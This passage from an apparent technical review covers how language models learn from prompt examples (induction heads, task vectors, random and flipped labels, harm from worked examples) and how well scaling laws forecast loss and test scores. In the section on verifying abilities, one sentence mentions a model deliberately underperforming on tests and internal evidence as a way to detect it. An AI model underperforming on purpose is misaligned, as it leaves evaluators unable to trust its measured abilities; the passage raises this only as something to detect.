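| Generalizing | Averages over the sequence and predicts the common states | Finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them (an induction circuit) |
| Memorizing | Uses the frequencies to identify a stored chain | Encodes every neighbouring pair, averages the codes, and uses the average to identify a stored chain |

The researchers call the average in the memorizing circuits a task vector. To test what it does, they took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities. This is good evidence that the later layers use the vector to determine which chain's probabilities to follow.

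Which circuit formed depended partly on the random seed. With about 94 training chains, some networks soon developed the induction circuit, while others that differed only in their seed still lacked it after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues explain that whichever circuit predicts better early on gets most of the further training. When they slowed the learning of the induction circuit, the network needed about twice as many chains to generalize. When they sped up memorization by supplying the identity of the chain, it needed about ten times as many.

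Large models also have mechanisms that are not obviously explained by literal copying or a single task vector. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B prompts such as "lamp river lamp, stone cup stone, door grass", where the answer is "door". They used arbitrary tokens and never repeated one between examples, so an ordinary induction head had nothing useful to copy. The model still got 95% right after two examples.

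Researchers found three groups of attention heads that each handle one step in completing a pattern. Heads in early layers mark each word by its role in the pattern, so that "lamp" and "stone" both count as A. Heads in middle layers predict the next role from the sequence of roles, and heads in late layers retrieve the word that has that role in the current example. The middle heads do induction on roles instead of words and are distinct from the model's ordinary induction heads.

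### The gradient-descent account

Another theory is that in-context learning is a kind of training that happens inside the network while it reads. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. Von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), showed that one attention layer can reproduce a step of gradient descent without changing any of the model's weights.

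Suppose the prompt contains $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a number $y_i$, and the task is to find a rule $w$ such that $y = w\cdot x$. Starting from $w=0$, one step of size $\eta$ on half the mean squared error gives

$$w=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat y=w\cdot x_q=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

where $x_q$ is the new input. The right-hand expression is also what a simplified attention head computes, if $x_q$ is the query, each $x_i$ is a key and each $y_i$ is a value. The simplification is to use the raw products $x_i\cdot x_q$ as weights, without the exponentials in ordinary attention.

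If the examples are $1\to2$ and $2\to4$, the new input is 3 and $\eta=0.2$, then the sum of $y_i x_i$ is 10, so $w = 0.2\times10/2 = 1$ and the prediction is 3. The right answer is 6. A second layer can take a second step, which raises $w$ to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and further layers bring the prediction closer to 6. Von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers with this simplified attention, trained on such regression problems, learned weights that behaved much like the construction.

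This account may not extend to language models. Von Oswald's networks trained on regression problems, whereas language models train on text and use ordinary attention. Kapl and colleagues, who include von Oswald, describe the evidence as coming from "restricted regression settings". Similar predictions also don't establish which algorithm a network uses, because different methods of fitting a line can give nearly the same answer. For example, Wurgaft and colleagues described their regression transformers as a blend of ridge regression and memorized rules, without invoking gradient descent.

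The order of the examples also doesn't affect the sum in the formula. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi objected in 2023 that in-context learning in language models and gradient descent respond differently to the order of demonstrations. The construction proves that attention can learn a simple rule from scratch, but it's weak evidence that a language model does this when it reads a prompt.

### Forecasting when induction heads form

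The formation of induction heads is unusually predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes $B$ (the number of text sequences per weight update) and context lengths $C$ (the number of tokens per sequence). They fitted a formula for the number of updates before induction heads begin to form:

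$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

The formula omits model size because it made no significant difference. For $B=512$ and $C=1{,}024$, the numerator is about 574,000, $B^{0.37}$ is about 10.1 and $C^{0.62}$ is about 73.5, which gives about 780 updates. Each update covers $512\times1{,}024$, or 524,288, tokens, so induction heads should begin to form after about 410 million tokens.

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens |
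|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

Larger updates reduce the number of updates required but increase the total number of tokens. This may partly explain why earlier papers reported such different starting points, from 64 million tokens to several billion.

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The result held across three random seeds in the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues checked. But they fitted the formula to finished runs, and even a correlation this high over so wide a range allows sizeable errors for individual runs.

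The formula also assumes text with enough repetition. In ordinary text cut into sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads never formed. Aoyama and colleagues also controlled how often A recurs after an earlier pair A B (frequency) and how often B then follows it again (reliability). Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, even though both settings have the same number of repeated pairs. Training doesn't favour a circuit that copies the earlier continuation if doing so is usually wrong.

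Theory doesn't yet explain the formula. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Gibson and colleagues found that the time grows nearly in proportion to context length in their own simplified network, also by derivation. Both trends are the opposite of the formula's, in which longer contexts mean fewer updates.

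The difference probably comes from the tasks. In Muşat and colleagues' task, the model answers one question per sequence, so extra context mainly adds wrong items to search through. In ordinary text, a longer sequence also provides more tokens to predict and more repeated pairs to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar conflict with another study.

None of this predicts accuracy on any task. The formula predicts that induction heads form at the same point in training in a 50-million-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one with the same batch size and context length, although larger models are much better at few-shot tasks. Earlier formation isn't always better. With a context length of 1,024 and a fixed number of training tokens, increasing the batch size kept making induction heads form earlier, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of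 64 and then got worse. The formula also doesn't cover function vector heads, which matter more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy and appeared much later in the Pythia models.

### Can a mechanism verify an ability?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes two standard tests of a proposed circuit. The circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour when activity in the rest of the network is made uninformative. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and other components may handle the unusual cases. Those cases may be the ones that matter to someone trying to verify an ability.

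The induction circuit can do very well on tests of this kind. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 127-million-parameter model on English, replaced its vocabulary-specific parts and trained it again on different English text. The first round of training gave it a large head start over a model with random weights. When they copied only the induction circuit and the first layer, which feeds the circuit, into an otherwise random model, that model got 79% of the head start after 30 million words. Copying the same layer with six random heads gave 37%. When they randomized the circuit in the original model, only 6% of the head start remained.

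Fittschen and colleagues also wrote an induction circuit into a random network by hand, and this gave the full benefit of transfer. After 30 million words, the network's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the fully transferred model and 88.4 for the random start. This is much stronger evidence of cause than two curves that rise together. But they measured only perplexity and tested no in-context or downstream task, so the result doesn't show that the circuit gives a model any particular ability. The original model's advantage had also nearly disappeared by 300 million words, because the random model had learned its own circuit.

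When heads are correlated, researchers can rule out a rival mechanism only if they already know how to score it, and in 2022 nobody had a score for function vector heads. Some unknown type of head could likewise be responsible for part of the effect that Yin and Steinhardt attribute to function vector heads. Ablation can also understate the importance of a group of heads. If other heads can do the same job, removing the group may change little even though the model normally uses it.

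Evidence from mechanisms is also not fully independent of ordinary testing. A function vector score depends on whether the model answers a task correctly, so researchers need task questions and an answer key to find function vector heads. They can measure a head's induction score on random tokens, but that score measures only how well the head locates repeated sequences.

Knowing the mechanism is most useful for predicting how a model will do on cases the test didn't cover. In the small Markov-chain networks, someone who finds the memorizing circuit can expect failure on new chains, even if the network scores very well on the training chains. Nobody understands a frontier model this completely. Failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because the model may do it in a way researchers haven't discovered. Internal evidence might still help reveal a model that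 is deliberately underperforming.

Internal signs have rarely predicted an ability before it appeared. Barez and colleagues report that in nearly all the supporting studies, researchers found the sign after training, when they already knew the ability had appeared, and then traced it back through saved checkpoints.

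## Do examples teach a new task or point to one the model already knows?

Suppose a prompt shows eight film reviews, each with the label "positive" or "negative", and then a ninth with no label. A model can get the ninth right in two ways. It may recognise sentiment analysis, which is common in pretraining text, and judge the review as it would have done anyway. Or it may work out from the eight pairs which kind of review gets which label. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these task recognition and task learning. By their definition, a model that only recognises tasks uses the example inputs $x_i$ and the labels $y_i$ but ignores which label goes with which input:

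$$p\big(y\mid x_{\text{test}},\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)=p\big(y\mid x_{\text{test}},\{x_i\},\{y_i\}\big)$$

Shuffling the labels would leave its answers unchanged.

The difference matters to anyone testing a model before release. If examples only point to tasks the model already knows, its abilities depend on its training data, and a tester who knew that data well could list the tasks worth checking. If examples can teach new tasks, users can give the model abilities after release that nobody tested, so the tester would also need to know how much the model can learn from a prompt.

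In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assume that pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, much as Xie and colleagues do in their Bayesian account. They prove that a model can then pick up any of those tasks efficiently from a prompt, and conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. But the theorem covers only tasks in the mixture, so it doesn't show whether examples can teach a new one.

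### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative". They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. The two largest models were tested on only six of the datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0–5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Prompts with random labels usually still scored higher than prompts with no demonstrations.

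They then replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, which lowered scores by 3–16 points in all but one set-up. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5–16 points when the model predicted the label from the text in the usual way. So the models mainly used the examples to identify the kind of text and the set of possible answers. Scores also rose little beyond eight examples, as one would expect if the models only had to recognise the task.

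Yoo and colleagues replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) that averages hid large differences between tasks. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels on 17 classification datasets. On average, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. With two possible labels, random labelling makes about half of them wrong, so this slope implies a loss of about 15 points. On a hate speech dataset the slope was 0.815, and the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost as much as 80 points when every label was wrong. On some other datasets, wrong labels made no difference or helped slightly.

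The datasets with the flattest slopes were mostly ones where the models did little better than chance even with correct labels, so wrong labels could hardly lower their accuracy. This probably explains part of the original result, since Min and colleagues note that several of their model set-ups were no better than guessing on many datasets. They also often used a "channel" method, which scores how probable the text is given each label, and Yoo and colleagues found that this method makes models less sensitive to wrong labels.

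### Flipped and meaningless labels

Random labels follow no rule, so they can't show whether a model could have learned one. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested labels that followed a rule but differed from those the model would normally predict. One experiment flipped every label, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive". Another replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". The table shows what each reading predicts on a two-label task when the flipped-label answers are scored against the normal labels.

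| Labels in the examples | Recognition only | Learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Well above 50% | Well above 50% |
| Random | Well above 50% | About 50% |
| Flipped | Well above 50% | Well below 50% |
| "Foo" and "bar" | About 50% | Well above 50% |

With 16 examples per label, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% when the example labels were correct and 22.5% when they were flipped. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. Small models barely changed their answers. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about chance, so size alone doesn't explain which models can override what they learned in pretraining.

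Replacing the labels in the examples with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar" hurts small models more than large ones. With these labels, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it at 540 billion. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern on 16 datasets. Accuracy with meaningless labels improved with more parameters and more examples, and 16 examples were enough for the largest GPT-3 and OPT models to match their scores with normal labels. When the normal labels were assigned at random, even models of 350 million parameters scored above chance, but accuracy didn't improve with more parameters or more examples.

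Instruction tuning made models better at learning new labels but also more likely to keep the usual meanings of familiar ones. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after fine-tuning on written instructions. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat its base model by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, while PaLM fell as low as 31%. Base models can also have trouble overriding the usual meanings. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even with the largest number of examples tested.

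Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities to recognize a known task and to learn a new one compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is correlated with worse in-context learning.

Success with the labels "foo" and "bar" is still weak evidence that a model can learn a new task. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to match the two groups to the two labels, and there are two ways to do that. Pan and colleagues concede that the model may be mapping the examples back to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

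### Rules the model has not seen

A better test uses a rule that the model can't have learned from text about the subject. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, generated nine such tasks from artificial strings of symbols. In one, the model had to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an even number of zeros. In others, it had to decide whether one string was the reverse of another, or whether a list of moves led out of a maze. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 each made 1.89 million predictions, with between 0 and 100 examples in the prompt.

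The models did use the examples. When de Wynter replaced the words of the instructions with random words, accuracy was low with few examples but came close to accuracy with the real instructions once there were enough. In one maze task, accuracy without instructions averaged 9% with two examples and 77% with 100. This rise overstates how much of the maze rule the models learned. Guessing should get about 50%, but de Wynter counted unreadable answers as wrong, so the models also had to learn the answer format.

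The models learned some tasks much better than others. The best average accuracy was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string but 63% for checking a complete route through a maze, although a simple machine with a fixed amount of memory can do either task. Accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples, especially when the model wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example had the label "no". Examples with only one label are a poor way to teach a rule, so the model may have been getting the rule from the instructions and only the form of the data from the examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real learning but not robust.

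These models are now old, and de Wynter didn't test reasoning models but predicted they would do better while remaining inconsistent between similar tasks. Newer results do show learning. GPT-6.1-Terra's success on the fruit-word puzzle is hard to explain as recognition, because fruit words have no usual places on a graph. Yang and colleagues' made-up word endings are a similar case, though some models only copied the nearest example. Niu and colleagues conclude in *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but isn't an independent algorithm for manipulating symbols.

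A tester working from a list of tasks in the training data would therefore miss some of what users can get a model to do. But success on one invented rule doesn't reliably predict success on another, even when the two look equally simple.

### How accuracy changes as examples are added

A few examples should be enough if a model only needs to recognise a task, but accuracy should keep rising with more examples if it has to learn one. The results roughly fit this prediction. In Min and colleagues' tests on familiar tasks, scores flattened at about eight examples, while in de Wynter's tests on artificial tasks they peaked at 50–100. The gains were also more than twice as steep for prompts without instructions as for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

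Longer contexts have made it practical to put hundreds of examples in a prompt, a method called many-shot prompting. Agarwal and colleagues reported in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) that this improved performance on both natural-language and other problems. De Wynter, whose results agree, notes that Agarwal and colleagues' main results came from a single model.

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula that predicts a score from training compute and prompt length together. For prompts that fit within the model's context limit, it is approximately

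$$P=\left[1-e^{-A\,(C/C_0)^{\alpha}}\right]\times\left[1-e^{-B\,(n/n_0)^{\beta}}\right]$$

where $P$ is the score from 0 to 1, $C$ is the training compute and $n$ is the length of the prompt in tokens. The other letters are constants that they fitted separately for each kind of task. Each bracket rises towards 1 and levels off. Because the formula multiplies them, extra examples can't make up for a lack of training compute. A further factor cuts the score sharply once the prompt exceeds the context limit.

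They fitted the formula to 12 versions of Llama-2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation into English. Prompts contained up to 511 examples. The average error was 1.0 point on arithmetic, 3.7 on common sense and 0.7 on translation.

Montgomery and colleagues refitted the formula using only prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, then used it to predict results on longer ones. The errors were 1.7, 6.7 and 0.6 points. This is a good result, but a curve that has already levelled off is fairly easy to predict, and most of the gain on translation came from the first few examples.

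Predicting other models' scores was harder. The table gives the actual score minus the prediction, in points, for five models not used in the fit.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 × 10²² | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 3.8 × 10²² | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0 × 10²³ | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.2 × 10²³ | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
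| Gemma-2-27B | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |

The paper describes this as generalising across three orders of magnitude of compute, but compute varies by a factor of about 80 across the five models. The largest used about 13 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

Some of the small errors are also large relative to the predicted scores. With the fitted constants for arithmetic, the first bracket is about 0.10 at Gemma-2-2B's compute. The formula therefore predicts a score of at most about 10%, however many examples the prompt contains, and an error of 6.6 points is more than half of that.

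The compute part of the formula was also fitted to very little data. The 12 versions of Llama-2 have almost exactly two levels of compute, because extending a model's context takes hardly any extra training. The first bracket has two adjustable values, because $A$ and $C_0$ affect the result only through $A/C_0^{\alpha}$ and so act as a single constant. A curve with two adjustable values can pass through almost any two rising points. The close fit to Llama-2 is therefore no evidence that the compute curve has the right shape, and only the five other models test it. Llama-2-70B, from the same family, was the easiest to predict.

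### When examples do harm

In this formula, extra examples never lower the score until the context is full, but they often lower the scores of reasoning models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek warned that few-shot prompting of its reasoning model R1 "consistently degrades its performance". It advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format.

Worked examples can lower a model's accuracy even when a reasoning model wrote them. The usual examples date from weaker models and may lower accuracy because they are worse than what a reasoning model would write for itself. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *From Harm to Help* by giving five models, with up to 32 billion parameters, long solutions written by R1 to closely related problems. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, accuracy fell by roughly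 6–16 points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it fell by 1–5 points with one example and 4–8 with three.

They found that models often treated a similar question as if it were the same one and copied steps from the example. Models also failed to adapt a useful method. One question required that no occupied chair have occupied chairs on both sides, which rules out three occupied chairs in a row. The worked example had ruled out adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly did the same.

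The examples did contain useful information, though. Wang, Liang and colleagues had models compare the two problems, write down which ideas carried over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the worked solution. With this method, GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, rose from 34% to 48% on AIME, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 12 points over its score with no examples.

Some evidence points the other way. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that a single example gave the best or nearly the best score on the 2024 AIME for most sizes of R1, and that further examples rarely helped. It puts the gain for the 32-billion-parameter version at 467% over direct prompting. A gain that large requires a starting score below 18%, but DeepSeek reported 79.8% for the full-size R1 on the same competition. The direct prompt may have been a bad one for these models.

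Even correct, well-formatted examples can mislead ordinary chat models. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models up to the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 generations. For sentiment analysis, they changed examples such as "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say…" and corrected the label to "negative". Every prompt still stated the task and contained 32 correct examples. Accuracy fell as they changed more of the examples, sometimes below the zero-shot score. The drop was generally larger for smaller models and harder tasks. Qiu and colleagues think that a prompt full of negations leads the model to expect reversed meanings in ordinary sentences too.

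Choosing examples more carefully doesn't reliably help either. Cheng and colleagues tried several methods of picking eight relevant examples for strong models, and most did no better than a prompt with no examples. The best of the few exceptions, with four or six examples, gained only about 0.2 points.

A few-shot score can understate what a reasoning model can do. The examples may lead it to copy the wrong method or leave out its working, as happened in Ariel and colleagues' tests. A base model may need the same examples just to produce an answer in the right form. Giving both models the same five-shot prompt can therefore make the reasoning model's advantage seem smaller than it is.

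## How well can scores be forecast from smaller training runs?

The largest training runs cost too much to repeat, so developers want to predict the results beforehand. They train a series of much smaller models (a "ladder"), fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to train. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Montgomery and colleagues' formula for prompt length is an example, though it was based on only two levels of training compute. With better data, the method predicts loss very well and test scores much less reliably.

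### The loss law

Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the most widely used formula for loss in 2022. In the notation of Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, it is

$$L(N,D)=e+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to finished runs.

- $e$ is the irreducible loss. Earlier text rarely determines the next token completely, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss.
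- $a/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
- $b/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

Either of the last two terms can limit how far the loss can fall. If $D$ stays fixed, adding parameters cannot bring the loss below $e+b/D^{\beta}$.

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3, ten times as many parameters halves the second term, because $10^{0.3}$ is about 2, and ten times as many tokens halves the third. Doing both takes a hundred times the compute, since compute is roughly $6ND$. So each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss above $e$. More generally, if a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and tokens, that part shrinks in proportion to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where $C$ is the compute.

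The fitted constants also determine the best way to split compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. With GPT-3's compute, that ratio gives a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, instead of 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

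A formula can predict loss well and still get the best model size wrong, because quite different constants can fit the same losses. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a comparison of methods for fitting scaling laws, found that the formula above extrapolated loss better than a plain power law but did not predict the best model size any better.

The formula also leaves out everything about a run except $N$ and $D$. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) replaces it with a neural network that takes the full training configuration as input. The network's errors were 20–40% lower than the formula's, including on runs with up to ten times the compute of any in its training data.

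### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known forecasts of this kind appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For the loss, OpenAI fitted

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

with $b$ negative and $c$ as the irreducible loss, using models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began and used none of the run's partial results. The text for measuring the loss was OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell very close to the curve. OpenAI published this as a chart with no figure for the error, and it kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

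OpenAI also forecast performance on HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short Python functions. A problem's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that work. For a set of problems $P$, the fitted law was

$$-\mathrm{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))]=\alpha\,C^{-k}$$

where $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants, unrelated to those in the loss law. This time the smaller models had at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. The published chart covers the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the other forecasts did almost as well, except on the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

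That extrapolation was impressive, but it covers less than a forecast of "the HumanEval score" would. The mean log pass rate gives much more weight to hard problems than an ordinary average does. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average is 50%, but the exponential of its mean log pass rate is 30%. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, so OpenAI could include only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The law therefore excludes problems that small models never solve, which are the ones where a new ability would be most noticeable.

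In the Hindsight Neglect test, a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, when the outcome suggests the opposite answer. Among OpenAI's smaller models, scores fell as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the decline, so extending the trend would have predicted the wrong direction. OpenAI cited this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. It planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

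### Registered forecasts since GPT-4

Marin, an open project that trains language models, has since publicly registered several forecasts. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes its first set of scaling models, the project predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter run to within 0.2%. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run, which trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin extrapolated less far than OpenAI did, but it published the smaller models and the size of the error.

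The next forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time, and Marin registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before training it (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The final loss was lower than predicted, which is a better result but still a forecasting error.

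*Meta Models* (2026) compares three forecasts for a larger Marin run, using evaluations from after the forecast date of 25 August 2026. The learned forecasts come from TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data.

| Forecast | Data it used | Mean error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large run | 0.0216 |
| Marin's official law | Smaller runs | 0.0576 |
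| TabPFN | Smaller runs | 0.0788 |

The official law beat TabPFN when both used only the smaller runs, so the improvement probably came more from including the first few percent of the large run than from the choice of method. All 14 later evaluations fell inside TabPFN's 90% intervals, but successive evaluations of one run are closely related, so this is much weaker evidence than 14 separate runs would be. Marin's public log marked the run as crashed in September, about 15% of the way through. TabPFN's forecast for the end of training, a loss of 2.031 with an interval from 1.850 to 2.455, remains untested.

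### From log probability to accuracy

A good loss forecast doesn't automatically give a good forecast of a test score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where the predictability disappears on multiple-choice tests. Scoring a question takes four steps:

1. Take the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of all the text it could have produced.
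2. Take the exponential to get an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share among them.
4. Count the question as right if the correct answer has the largest share.

For each question, they calculated the correlation between the result of each step and training compute, across five families of models and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, log probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Step 2 doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlations stayed the same. After step 3, only about 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75, and step 4 lowered the correlations further.

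The trouble starts when the wrong options enter the calculation. Here is an invented question for which a larger model improves on the right answer and still loses the mark:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Probability of wrong option 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Probability of wrong option 2 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Probability of wrong option 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
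| Loss on the right answer | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| Right answer's share of the options | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives less probability to text that isn't one of the options, and more to both the right answer and the most probable wrong one. The loss falls by 0.41, the right answer's share of the probability given to the options doesn't change, and the accuracy falls from 1 to 0.

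Replacing accuracy with a smoother measure, such as the Brier score, doesn't fix this. The Brier score is the sum of the squared errors in the shares, so lower is better, and in this example it worsens from 0.50 to 0.55. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it followed compute about as closely as the right answer's share did, which was more closely than accuracy but much less closely than the log probability.

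These effects also don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only when one of them overtakes the right answer or falls behind it. In their data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Forecasting accuracy this way would require a separate curve for every wrong option on every question, and they left open whether anyone can fit and extend such curves.

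Scores on questions with free-form answers, which have no listed wrong options, have also proved difficult to forecast. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) forecast the chance that a 12-billion-parameter model would solve a mathematics problem at least once in $k$ attempts. On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable for one or 100 attempts only if the largest of the smaller models had at least about 1/100 of the target model's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the minimum was about 1/30.

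Another method forecasts the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a written reference solution. Models with 1/100,000 of the target's compute were enough to get stable estimates of the constants linking the two, but the resulting forecasts were no better overall. To use this method before a training run, a developer would also have to forecast the probability itself.

### Two steps or one

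Many forecasters predict accuracy in two steps. They first predict the task loss $\ell$, the average negative log probability of the correct answers on the test, and then convert it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\ell(C)=\epsilon+\frac{A}{C^{\gamma}},\qquad \text{accuracy}=q+\frac{m}{1+e^{\,s(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

Here $q$ is the accuracy from guessing, $m$ is the most a model can gain over guessing, $s$ is the steepness of the curve, and $\ell_0$ is the task loss at the curve's midpoint. Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3, and Marin used one to forecast scores on HumanEval, GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

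The first step has good support. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener et al., 2025) found that a model's training loss predicts its loss on other kinds of text through a simple power law. The predictions held at 20 times the largest compute used to fit the law.

The second step can turn a small error in task loss into a large error in accuracy, and this risk is greatest where the model's accuracy is improving fastest. For a four-option test with $q=0.25$, $m=0.70$, $s=8$ and $\ell_0=1$, a predicted task loss of 1.00 gives an accuracy of 60%. If the actual task loss is 1.05, the accuracy is 53%. The same error at a task loss of 2 makes almost no difference, because the curve is flat there.

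Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the task loss. They rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, call the result $Q$, and fit

$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.15, each hundredfold increase in compute halves $-\log Q$. A model that starts with $-\log Q=1$ on a four-option test is right 53% of the time. The law predicts 70% after the first hundredfold increase and 83% after the second.

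Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the law to the smaller runs and used it to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while the two-step method had an average error of 4.4 or 4.7, depending on the curve used in the second step.

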